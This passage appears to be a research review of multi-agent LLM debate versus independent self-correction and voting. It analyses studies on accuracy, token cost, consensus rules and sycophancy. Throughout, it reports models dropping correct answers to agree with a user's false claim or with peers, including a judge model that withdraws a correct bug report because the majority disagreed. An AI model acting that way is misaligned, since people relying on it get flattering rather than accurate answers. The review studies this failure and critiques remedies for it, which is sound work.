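In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna compared debating agents with agents that revised alone. Ten copies of one model answered a question and then revised their answers twice, under one of three conditions:

- In the debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, how confident they said they were, and a shortened version of their reasoning.
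- In isolated self-correction, each agent got a revision prompt with the same structure and its own previous answer, but nothing from its peers.
- In the third condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated questions.

The most common answer won in all three. After isolated self-correction, this is still an independent vote.

The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects that the researchers call MMLU-Hard. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, and every other test used 100 questions. The researchers ran each test three times.

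| Model and benchmark | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Alone (%) | Unrelated reasoning (%) | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
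| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard rose from 25.6% to 58.8% with debate, but control agents that never saw a peer's answer reached 61.0%. The increase is therefore not evidence that debate helped.

This result also helps answer the earlier question of how often debate finds an answer that no agent gave at first. At least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer in round 0 on only 39.7% of the GSM-Hard questions. Debate must therefore have solved at least 19% of all the questions after every agent had first answered wrongly, and self-correction at least 21%. Discussion wasn't necessary for these recoveries. A second attempt may have helped so much because the first prompt limited agents to four lines of working and the revision prompt didn't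 repeat this limit.

The self-correction control measures how many right answers agents lose just by trying again. In the last revision on GSM-Hard, Qwen agents abandoned 6.9% of their right answers in the debate and 6.2% when working alone, so peers caused very little of the loss for this model. The unrelated-reasoning control tests whether a longer prompt is enough to lower accuracy. It wasn't for Qwen, which was more accurate with unrelated reasoning than with relevant reasoning on both benchmarks. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated text may have helped a little by showing agents useful ways of calculating.

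In the GSM-Hard debate, Ministral's agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers in the last revision, the worst figure in the study. Reading unrelated reasoning lowered the group's accuracy from 48.3% to 31.3%, and reading relevant reasoning lowered it to 20.7%. Unrelated text was therefore enough to cause more than half of the drop. Sycophancy is a poor explanation for this drop because it should make agents agree more, and they agreed less after debating (42.3%) than after revising alone (55.2%).

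### How far the results generalise

Agents working alone beat debating agents in all six rows of the table, but some of the gaps are tiny. For Llama on GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna report a 15.5% probability that such a gap would arise by chance if the methods were equally good. But in 300 attempts, self-correction solved 20 questions that debate missed, and debate solved 15 that self-correction missed. The test they name gives a probability of about 50% for those counts. The probabilities they report for the other small gaps may also be too low.

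Qwen's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard isn't stable either. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%. Debate also came out ahead in two smaller tests:

- A group of five Llamas and five Ministrals scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard by debating and 50.0% by revising alone, although the same mixture did worse with debate on MMLU-Hard.
- Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard by debating, 87.0% by revising alone and 86.0% by voting on its first answers.

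Each of these tests used 100 questions and one run. Li and colleagues also found that private revision did worse than debate. The safer conclusion from the main table is that debate gave these models no accuracy advantage despite using more tokens.

A longer single attempt used even fewer tokens. One Qwen agent told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with 619 tokens, the same accuracy as ten agents revising alone. It reached only 43.5% on GSM-Hard, so a longer attempt didn't always replace revision.

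The main experiments used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a single debate prompt. The prompt told agents to evaluate their peers' reasoning carefully and warned that this reasoning might be wrong, but it didn't require them to find a specific error or assign any agent to criticise. The paper describes the self-correction prompt without printing it, so it's hard to know how closely the two prompts matched.

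### When following the majority isn't sycophancy

Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopted their peers' most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, a frequency they call the modal sycophancy rate. Among the three small models, the rate was highest for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. Agreement, the average share of agents giving their group's most common answer, reached 90.1% there by the end of the debate.

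But agreement was already 87.2% before the agents read anything. In two appendix tables, the researchers count every agent whose answer matches the most common peer answer, whether or not the agent changed its answer. If they calculated the 85.5% the same way, it could be that high even if no agent changed its answer. On MMLU-Hard, agents that read about unrelated questions also "adopted" the most common peer answer about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance with four options.

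Agents that self-corrected alone ended with 81.7% agreement on the same questions, about eight points lower than with debate. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the difference was 21 points. This is good evidence that peers affect answers, but agents that treat their peers' answers as evidence would also end up closer together.

The researchers then varied how many peers each Qwen agent could read:

| Peers read | Adoption, MMLU-Hard (%) | Agreement (%) | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
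|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 60.7 | 7,854 |
| 4 | 79.8 | 85.4 | 59.7 | 10,316 |
| 9 | 85.5 | 90.1 | 60.7 | 17,401 |

With two peers, agreement was about the same as among agents working alone, yet the adoption rate was still 77.2%, so peer pressure can't explain most of it. Accuracy hardly changed with the number of peers, so reading fewer peers' answers only saved tokens. On GSM-Hard, the adoption rate rose from 69.4% with two peers to 73.4% with nine, and accuracy again changed little.

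Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, had the highest adoption rate on GSM-Hard, 95.4%, but its agents abandoned none of their correct answers in the last revision. A high adoption rate therefore doesn't mean that agents are giving up correct answers. The model scored lower with debate (58.6%) than with self-correction (63.0%), so debate may have been less useful for correcting its errors.

### Right answers that lose the vote

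When the debate ended, at least one of the ten Ministral agents had the right answer on 53.0% of the GSM-Hard questions, but the vote chose it on only 20.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this 32.3-point difference the oracle gap, because an oracle could have picked the right answer whenever an agent gave it. They attribute such gaps mainly to sycophancy.

On multiple-choice questions, a large gap can come from guessing. If ten agents guess at random among four options, at least one is right 94% of the time, while the vote is right only 25% of the time. The gap is 69 points even though the agents know nothing. Copying can make the gap smaller by removing minority answers, right ones included. This fits the MMLU-Hard results, where the gap was larger among agents that never saw each other:

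| Model | Gap after debate (points) | Gap after revising alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7 | 21.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3 | 41.7 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna also write that the adoption rate was the strongest predictor of the gap. Across their six model-benchmark pairs, the correlation is about −0.6, so higher adoption tended to go with smaller gaps. Ministral on GSM-Hard had the lowest adoption rate (26.5%) and the largest gap.

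With Qwen on MMLU-Hard, debating agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones, yet the group did worse than agents working alone. By the two-rate formula from the first section, those rates improve average accuracy only while it is below 59.4%. The agents were right about 60% of the time, so debate was not improving their average accuracy. The researchers' other argument against the vote, that it cancelled out the agents' progress, is therefore wrong.

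The gap is more informative for Ministral on GSM-Hard, because agents rarely guess the right number. Self-correction solved 100 cases there that debate did not. At least one agent started with the right answer in 96 of them, and a majority did in 56. These 56 are collapses in the strict sense, since a majority vote before the debate would have been right.

### Verdicts without reasons

To find out whether agents respond to arguments or just to answers, Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, showed them one without the other. Seven models from seven providers judged whether computer programs were correct. On 280 programs, Shu compared their first verdicts with their verdicts after four different kinds of second round:

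| What the judges saw | All seven agree (%) |
|---|---|
| First verdict, nothing from peers | 43.2 |
| Request for a second look, nothing from peers | 83.6 |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2 |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6 |
| Peers' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9 |

Asking Shu's judges to look again produced about 80% of the increase in agreement, and adding reasons to the real verdicts contributed only 4.3 points. The judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in each of the four second rounds. The small effect of reasons seems to conflict with Batra and colleagues' finding that reasoning had more influence than answers alone, but Shu's judges saw at most 400 characters of each peer's reasoning.

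Shu argues that peers mainly determine the direction of the changes. When the judges were shown random verdicts, 89.5% of their changes went towards the displayed majority. However, each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so about 99% of the displayed majorities must have favoured "correct". Judges that tend to move from "incorrect" to "correct" on a second look would produce nearly the same figure even if their peers had no influence on them.

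Some judges changed their verdicts much more often than others. In a debate with real peers, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts, while GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in the mixed groups above, changed 24.1%. One judge correctly found a bug but then withdrew its objection on the grounds that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Sycophancy is supposed to explain cases like this, in which a model abandons a correct answer only because the majority disagrees.

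Such cases were rare in the results, and the group's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4% over three rounds on 291 programs. But Shu had started with 600 programs and dropped any for which a judge gave an unreadable response. In the first round of debate, the judges had split four to three on 31.1% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The results therefore leave out many of the programs on which a judge could most easily have abandoned a correct verdict.

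## When the user's stated opinion biases every vote

Sycophancy towards the user can damage even an independent vote, because every agent reads the user's opinion in the same question. The damage depends on how often agents drop a correct answer to agree with the user.

Here is an invented example. Five independent agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. Then the user adds a false claim to the question, which makes each agent drop a correct answer 40% of the time, while agents that were already wrong stay wrong. Each agent's accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the accuracy of the vote falls to

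$$10(0.42)^3(0.58)^2 + 5(0.42)^4(0.58) + (0.42)^5 = 0.353$$

Each agent loses 28 points and the vote loses 48. With 101 agents, the vote would be right only about 5% of the time.

Majority voting lowers accuracy once the user's claim pushes each agent's accuracy below 50%. Here, that happens when agents drop more than two in seven (about 29%) of their correct answers. If they dropped only 20%, each agent would be right 56% of the time and the vote would be right 61.1% of the time.

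A false claim from the user also weakens the advantage that voting has when answers are numbers, because agents that follow the user all give the same wrong number. If agents are right 42% of the time and no two wrong answers match, the vote is right 69.7% of the time. That falls to 53.4%, counting ties as wrong, if the 28 percentage points of accuracy lost to the claim all go to the user's number and the other wrong answers still differ.

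### How often an opinion changes an answer

The 40% in the example is high but plausible. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), wrong opinions changed Llama 3.1 8B's answers on 32.8% of the MMLU questions that passed the paper's screening. That figure counts a question if at least one of the wrong opinions changed the answer, so a single opinion would probably change fewer answers.

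*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of their answers may have been wrong even without the user's opinion, so this isn't the rate at which they dropped correct answers. Within any model, the rate varied by at most 4.4 points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. A model that weighed the opinion as evidence should have agreed with experts more often.

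*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM models agreed with users about clearly wrong sums even when they could identify the sums as wrong, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the agreement either.

### Six models and a user who is always wrong

In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) put a group of six agents under this kind of pressure. The agents were two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and four Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. They discussed 250 MMLU questions on professional law, business ethics, elementary mathematics, machine learning and high school biology.

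For each question, the researchers picked a wrong option at random and presented it as the user's view. The prompt contained the question, a sentence beginning "My stance is that the correct answer is", and a request to judge whether this stance was factually correct. Agents could reply only "correct" or "incorrect".

In round 0, the agents answered alone. In each later round, they reread the user's claim along with their peers' latest one-word verdicts, and could keep or change their own. The paper gives the number of later rounds as four in one place and five in another. The majority of the final verdicts decided the outcome. Kasprova and colleagues don't explain how they scored three-to-three ties among the six agents, which would happen 18.5% of the time if each agent were independently right 70% of the time.

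They measured sycophancy towards the user in three ways:

- Agreement rate is the share of all questions on which a model endorses the user's wrong answer.
- Stance-change sycophancy is the same share, but only over questions where the model chose a different answer from the user's when asked neutrally.
- Confident sycophancy is the average probability that the model gives to the word "correct" on those same questions, whichever word it finally produces.

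Suppose a model answers 100 neutrally worded questions and picks the user's wrong option on 10 of them. When the prompt includes the user's claim, the model endorses it on those 10 and on 18 of the other 90. Its agreement rate is 28%, and its stance-change sycophancy is 18/90, or 20%. Confident sycophancy also counts near misses. If a model rejects two claims but gives "correct" a probability of 45% on one and 5% on the other, its stance-change sycophancy is zero and its confident sycophancy is 25%.

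Stance-change sycophancy includes switches from one wrong answer to another, so it isn't quite the rate at which agents drop correct answers. For example, if the right answer is A and a model picks C when asked neutrally, then endorses the user's B, the measure counts a change. The neutral question also has four options, while the question with the user's claim has only two possible replies, so a model might accept B because of the format. Asking "Is B the correct answer?" without mentioning a user's opinion would have been a better control.

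### Telling agents which peers are sycophantic

Kasprova and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they know which peers tend to side with users. They scored the models on 250 separate questions, ranked them, and gave each agent a label for every peer, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The simplest score used the answers the models gave when working alone. Two other scores came from practice discussions. One used the final answers, and the other added 0.2 each time a model switched to the user's side.

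The simplest labels worked best, raising the final majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points over the same discussion without labels. The smallest Llama gained the most, at 22 points, while the 7B Qwen showed no significant change with any labels. Kasprova and colleagues report a gain of 14 points in a repeat with 15 questions from each of 15 new subjects.

Without labels, the models' accuracy fell from round to round, while with labels it rose and then levelled off. The 10.5 points is therefore a gain over an unlabelled discussion that was itself lowering accuracy, not over an independent vote in round 0. Some of the gain may only recover what the discussion had lost. Kasprova and colleagues plot accuracy across rounds as curves but don't print the values.

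I think the design makes the labels look better than they are. The user was wrong every time, so "incorrect" was always the right reply, and an agent that rejected every claim without reading the question would score 100%. Accuracy in this test is therefore one minus the agreement rate. Kasprova and colleagues note that lower sycophancy went with higher accuracy, but this measure makes that almost inevitable. For the smallest Llama, accuracy rose by 22.0 points and sycophancy fell by 21.6.

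The explanation that came with the labels also hinted that the user might be wrong, because it mentioned agents that "validate the user's incorrect stance". The prompt without labels gave no such warning. Kasprova and colleagues tested random labels, which is a good control for this, and found that they also tended to reduce sycophancy, though generally by less than the real ones. Part of the 10.5 points therefore probably comes from the warning. A test in which the user is right half the time would show whether labels make agents more accurate or only more likely to disagree with the user.

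The researchers also argue that labels shifted influence towards the more reliable Qwen models. They counted a peer as influencing an agent whenever the agent switched to the verdict that peer had held in the previous round. The smallest Llama's share of influence over the larger Llama fell from 24% to 15%, but its share stayed at 27% over the 14B Qwen and rose from 23% to 25% over the 32B Qwen. With only two possible verdicts, an agent that switches matches every peer that held the other verdict, so this method counts all of them as influences, whether or not they were.

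### Bias before the discussion and bias from it

The study measures agreement with the user before and after discussion, but it can't cleanly separate the bias agents started with from the bias they passed on. Kasprova and colleagues call round 0 "a baseline of unbiased judgment", but the agents had already read the user's claim by then. Comparing round 0 with the neutral answers estimates the bias they started with, though the problem with the format still applies.

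Changes between round 0 and the last round may not come only from discussion, because the agents also reread the claim and answered again, and either could change a verdict without any peers. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, objections with no content changed 38.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, more than stated opinions did, but only 10.7% of Mistral 7B's. To measure the spread of sycophancy, the debate study would have needed two groups it didn't have: agents that reread the claim alone, and agents that discussed the same questions with no user opinion in the prompt.

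The effect of the labels is easier to interpret because all the discussions used the same prompt in round 0 and the labels appeared only afterwards. The 10.5-point gain must therefore come from later rounds, not from less biased first answers.

The first bias was also uneven. In tests before the discussions, the 14B Qwen endorsed the user's wrong answer on 43% of elementary maths questions and 50% of machine learning questions, while the 32B Qwen almost never did in any subject. Most combinations of model and subject showed no stance-change sycophancy. The invented example, in which every agent is equally easy to sway, is closer to five copies of one weak model than to this group. Since the user was always wrong, the 32B Qwen should have been right nearly every time, and asking it alone might have worked better than any discussion.

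Mixing models protects a vote only when the models don't share a weakness, and they can share one even when the user states no opinion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

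### Could debate repair a shared bias?

In the invented example, at least one of the five agents is right 93.4% of the time, but the vote is right only 35.3% of the time. So on about 58% of questions, someone has the right answer and gets outvoted. Debate could help on these questions if the agents with the right answer are more persuasive than the others. By the two-rate formula from the first section, a round of discussion raises average accuracy above 42% as long as wrong agents are more than 0.72 times as likely to switch to the right answer as right agents are to switch to a wrong one. In the counting model, where arguments have no effect, average accuracy would stay at 42%.

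The user's opinion is still in the prompt while the agents argue, and it may carry more weight than a peer's objection. *DialDefer* (2026) found that attributing a claim to a human instead of a language model shifted models' judgments by up to 17.7 points. An agent that has already endorsed the user's opinion may also be hard to persuade. Qian measured the probability that two open models gave to their current option on opinion questions. It barely changed after a peer pushed back, rising 3.0 points for one model and falling 1.3 for the other.

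Accuracy rose during the labelled discussions in Kasprova and colleagues' experiment, which offers some hope. But the agents exchanged only single words, so the experiment can't show whether a good argument would overcome the user's claim. The explanation of the labels had also hinted that the claim was wrong.

Starting a debate only when the agents disagree would miss the cases where a shared bias makes them agree. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, on hard science questions, neither agreement among a few samples nor a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token could identify the problems where voting would help.

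### Taking the opinion out of the prompt

A simpler remedy is to remove the user's opinion before any agent reads it. If this worked perfectly in the invented example, the vote's accuracy would return to 83.7% without any discussion.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, tested a version of this at the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable topics and turned each into statements of varying certainty, using phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". They compared ways of handling these statements with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two language models graded the replies for sycophancy. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model, where lower means less sycophantic.

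| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The answering model first rewrites it as a question | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites it and passes on only the question | −0.55 |

The last method did best, and only in that one of the four does the answering model never read the opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped less than the plain instruction did. Because the topics were debatable, the experiment measured agreement and flattery rather than accuracy. It therefore can't show how many votes the rewriting would keep correct.

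Rewriting the question would suit an independent vote well, since one extra call covers all the agents. But a mistake in the rewritten question would reach every agent. The rewrite also has to keep the user's facts. If someone writes "I think it's an allergy because the rash began after the new tablets", the system should drop the diagnosis and keep the rash and the tablets.

When the opinion has to stay in the prompt, asking a model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite may work better than telling it not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) report in *SWAY* that this method brought sycophancy close to zero across six models, and the models still responded to real evidence. Direct instructions reduced sycophancy moderately and sometimes backfired. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*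 that adopting a third-person perspective cut sycophancy by up to 63.8% in a debate scenario.

Training can also reduce the bias in all copies of a model at once. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained five models with several separate rewards, including one for resisting pressure and one for being factually correct. This reduced the effect of suggested answers by up to 17 points on a test with forms of pressure that the training hadn't included.

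Any of these remedies can overcorrect. *DialDefer* reports that attempts to reduce deference made models too sceptical, which would hurt a vote whenever the user is right. A fair test would therefore include both true and false user claims, and compare the majority vote when the opinion is in the prompt, when it is removed, and after a debate.

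## Voting compared with consensus as the way to end a discussion

A debate can end with a vote or continue until enough agents accept the same answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate systems, reports that 20.6% of them end by unanimous consensus and 13.4% by having a judge evaluate the arguments. Most experiments make it hard to tell how much this choice matters, because researchers usually change the prompts or the layout at the same time.

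Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (*Voting or Consensus?*, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of the decision rule by running the same kind of discussion under each of seven rules. They report that voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks and consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks.

### Seven decision rules

Three copies of Llama 3 discussed each question, each playing an expert, such as a scientist, that the model had invented for that question. There was no round 0 in which the agents answered independently. One agent proposed an answer, and the others replied in turn, improving it or proposing another. Every vote in the main experiment therefore came after the agents had seen a proposal and discussed it, so the results don't show how well voting works on independent answers, which Choi and colleagues tested.

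Under the consensus rules, each agent also states whether it agrees with the previous message. Depending on the rule, the discussion stops when more than 50% of the agents agree (majority consensus), more than 66% agree (supermajority) or all agree (unanimity). The last agent then writes the answer.

Under the voting rules, the agents discuss for three rounds, write their final solutions and then fill in ballots:

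- In simple voting, or plurality, each agent votes for one solution.
- In ranked voting, each agent orders the solutions from best to worst. The program adds up the positions, and the lowest total wins.
- In cumulative voting, each agent divides up to 25 points among the solutions.
- In approval voting, each agent votes for as many solutions as it likes.

After a tie, the agents discuss for another round and vote again, up to a limit of five rounds.

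The four voting rules can pick four different winners from the same opinions. Here are invented ballots from five agents choosing between answers A, B, C and D:

| Agent | Ranking | Points | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, C | A 10, B 8, D 7 | A, B, D |
| 2 | A, B, D, C | A 10, B 8, D 7 | A, B, D |
| 3 | B, D, C, A | B 10, D 8, C 7 | B, D |
| 4 | C, B, D, A | C 25 | C |
| 5 | D, B, C, A | D 10, B 8, C 7 | D |

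A wins the simple vote with two votes, while the others get one each. B wins the ranked vote because no agent ranks it lower than second. Its ranks add up to 9, against 12 for D, 14 for A and 15 for C. C wins the cumulative vote with 39 points, 25 of them from one very confident agent. D wins the approval vote with four approvals.

The result of a consensus rule can also depend on which answer comes up first. Suppose agents accept any proposal they would approve. If someone proposes B first, three of the five agree and majority consensus settles on B. If someone proposes D first, four agree and the group settles on D.

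### Results by task

The master's thesis behind the paper, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), gives the sample sizes. The knowledge tasks were 375 questions from MMLU, 374 from MMLU-Pro and 250 from GPQA. The reasoning tasks were 373 questions from SQuAD 2.0, 330 multi-step yes/no questions from StrategyQA and 152 long murder mysteries from MuSR. In the SQuAD 2.0 task, the agents look for an answer in a passage or report that it isn't there. The thesis also includes 252 hard maths problems that the paper leaves out. Each test ran three times.

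The table shows one average for the three consensus rules and another for three of the voting rules. It excludes approval voting, which often failed to produce a winner. "Single" is one agent reasoning step by step. Scores are accuracy in percent, except on SQuAD, where they measure word overlap with the reference answer.

| Task | 8B: single | Voting | Consensus | 70B: single | Voting | Consensus |
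|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Maths (thesis only) | 8.7 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 |

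The two headline figures are correct, but they are percentage-point differences and come only from the 8B model. Consensus led by 2.3, 4.9 and 1.3 points on the three knowledge tasks, an average of 2.8. Voting led by 13.1, 0.2 and 26.4 points on the three reasoning tasks, an average of 13.2. The relative gains would be about 8% and 30%. With the 70B model, consensus led by an average of 0.7 points on the knowledge tasks, and voting led by an average of 4.4 points on the reasoning tasks.

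Voting's 26.4-point lead over consensus on MuSR comes mostly from formatting problems. The 8B model scored 54.8% with voting, 28.4% with consensus and 29.5% alone. Each murder mystery has two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%, and voting barely beat that. Kaesberg warns that the model had trouble following the prompt both with consensus and alone. The 70B model followed the prompt, and with it voting no longer had a lead.

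Voting beat consensus on SQuAD with both models. Voting did much better when the passage contained the answer, and consensus did better when it didn't, so the overall gap depends on how many questions of each kind are in the test. But consensus with the 70B model scored almost 12 points below a single agent, so the gap may reflect a weakness in this version of consensus more than a strength of voting. The rules also differ in who writes the answer. In consensus, the last agent writes it from the recent messages, and extra words would lower the overlap score.

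Consensus beat voting on the maths problems, which Kaesberg classed as a logic task rather than a reasoning task. Including them in the reasoning average would cut voting's lead from 13.2 to 9.6 points with the 8B model and from 4.4 to 0.5 with the 70B model. The general advice to use voting for reasoning therefore depends largely on one reading-comprehension test.

The evidence for using consensus on knowledge tasks is noisy. With three agents, majority and supermajority consensus are the same rule, because two of the three (66.7%) are enough for either. Yet their scores differed by 3.5 points on StrategyQA with the 8B model and by 3.9 on SQuAD with the 70B model. Consensus's 2.8-point lead on knowledge tasks is smaller than both differences, though averaging over several rules and tasks removes some of the noise. The best evidence for consensus comes from MMLU-Pro with the 8B model, where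 all three consensus rules beat all four voting rules.

Kaesberg and colleagues write that they changed only the decision rule, but discussions also ran longer with voting, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 for consensus. Consensus may have done better on knowledge questions partly because the discussions were shorter. A fairer test would let agents vote after one round, or make them discuss for three before checking for consensus.

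Neither voting nor consensus helped the stronger 70B model much. Voting beat a single agent's step-by-step reasoning on two of the seven tasks, and consensus did so on one. Kaesberg estimates that, with the 8B model, voting took about 15 times as much computing time as a single step-by-step answer, and consensus took about five times as much. These figures are rough because they include time spent waiting in a queue.

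A later experiment suggests that the better rule depends on the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, gave three agents a statute and asked whether a legal claim followed from it. Averaged over three exams of 73 to 109 questions, consensus beat ranked voting by 3.7 points with Qwen3-30B and 3.4 with Qwen3-32B, while voting won by 2.1 with Qwen3-8B and 4.0 with Llama 3.1 8B. The paper attributes this to small models agreeing too easily and larger ones correcting each other, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The task looks more like reasoning than knowledge, so the larger models' results go against Kaesberg and colleagues' advice to use voting for reasoning tasks.

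*L-MAD* includes a vote over three independent samples. The vote did worse than both kinds of debate with Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-8B, and better than both with the other two models. However, the temperature was only 0.1, which put the vote at a disadvantage.

### More agents and more rounds

Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of agents and rounds of discussion on StrategyQA, always ending with a simple vote. With three agents, accuracy fell slightly as the discussion grew from one round to ten, apart from a sudden rise at the tenth. With three rounds, accuracy rose slightly as the group grew from one agent to ten. Both sets of results were noisy. *L-MAD* reports trends in the same directions with Qwen3-8B.

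The researchers suspect that long discussions drift from the question. They liken the benefit of extra agents to that of extra samples in self-consistency. If extra agents help for the same reason, some of the benefit may be available without any discussion. However, neither experiment compares the larger groups with a vote among the same number of independent answers.

### Separate first drafts

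Because the agents tended to refine the first proposal instead of offering their own, Kaesberg and colleagues tried two ways to get more varied answers. In All-Agents Drafting, each agent writes an answer before reading anyone else's, and the discussion then continues as usual. Collective Improvement is essentially the standard debate that Du and colleagues introduced, in which agents first answer alone and then all revise at the same time. The main experiment had therefore tested the decision rules on discussions in which agents worked less independently than in most of the debates in earlier sections.

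Both changes raised scores on StrategyQA. The paper reports gains of up to 3.3 points for All-Agents Drafting and 7.4 for Collective Improvement. The thesis, which also tested a judge, reports average scores of 58.3% for the ordinary discussion, 62.8% with All-Agents Drafting (a gain of 4.5 points) and 65.7% with Collective Improvement. The Collective Improvement average covers only voting and the judge, because consensus needs agents to speak in turn.

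Letting agents share only their reasoning, and not their final answers, had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell to 51.9%, and the agents' final solutions were more alike than with either of the other methods, so hiding the answers evidently didn't keep the agents independent.

The separate drafts could have been used to score an independent vote without generating more answers, but the researchers report no such score. A limit can still be calculated from the 55.5% that a single 8B agent got on StrategyQA when reasoning step by step. If three copies with that average accuracy vote independently on yes/no questions, the vote can be right at most 62.4% of the time, however the easy and hard questions are distributed. Collective Improvement got 65.7%, so counting three such answers can't fully explain its score. The expert personas or the repeated attempts might, and a larger independent vote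 might match it.

### Why approval votes tied

Kaesberg and colleagues report that approval voting with the 8B model failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases on MMLU, where 73% of the first votes were ties. With simple voting, fewer than 1% of the debates on the same task needed a second vote. Across the paper's six tasks, 43% to 67% of approval votes with the 8B model were still unresolved going into the fifth and last round, as were 83% to 93% with the 70B model. The last vote may have settled a few of these.

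The researchers blame the agents' agreeableness, since agents often approved every solution on the ballot. But approving several solutions isn't necessarily sycophantic, because agents vote on one another's solutions and identical answers appear on the ballot as separate entries. If three agents all answer B and each approves all three solutions, the program records a three-way tie, even though the group is unanimous and may well be right.

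The pattern of ties fits this explanation. Ties were most common with the stronger model, whose agents should agree on the right answer more often. They were least common on the maths problems, where wrong answers rarely match. On those problems, 16% of debates reached the last round with the 8B model and 51% with the 70B model. Merging identical answers before the vote would show how many ties were between different answers.

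To show sycophancy, the researchers would need cases where an agent rejected an answer on its own and then approved it after seeing that a peer supported it. The ballots don't record this, and they were anonymous, which makes deference to a particular peer less likely. Attaching names to the solutions did not consistently change accuracy.

Agents don't agree with every solution they are shown. In another experiment, Kaesberg asked agents individually whether they agreed with a proposed solution, and sometimes substituted one that another model had deliberately made wrong. Agents objected to about 60% of these wrong solutions on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, about 90% on StrategyQA and 99% on SQuAD. On StrategyQA, they also objected to about 70% of the group's real solutions when they saw only the answer, but to only about 10% when they could read the discussion. Reading the discussion made agents more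 accepting, whether because the arguments were good or because agents could see that others agreed.

The low scores for approval voting probably arose because the program lost or misread many of the answers, so they shouldn't count as evidence about the agents' judgement. With the 70B model, approval voting scored 46.4% on StrategyQA, worse than guessing, while a single agent answering directly scored 76.6%. When no solution wins, the program uses one agent's answer. The thesis describes this as the first agent's answer in one place and the last agent's in another, but either should have scored much higher than 46.4%.

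### Delegating votes between samples

The choice of rule also matters when there is no discussion. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, independently sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. A group keeps its whole vote if its eight answers all match. The more they vary, the more of its vote it passes on to groups with similar reasoning, as judged by a program that compares the texts. Those groups pass on part of what they receive in the same way, until every share of the vote is assigned to an answer.

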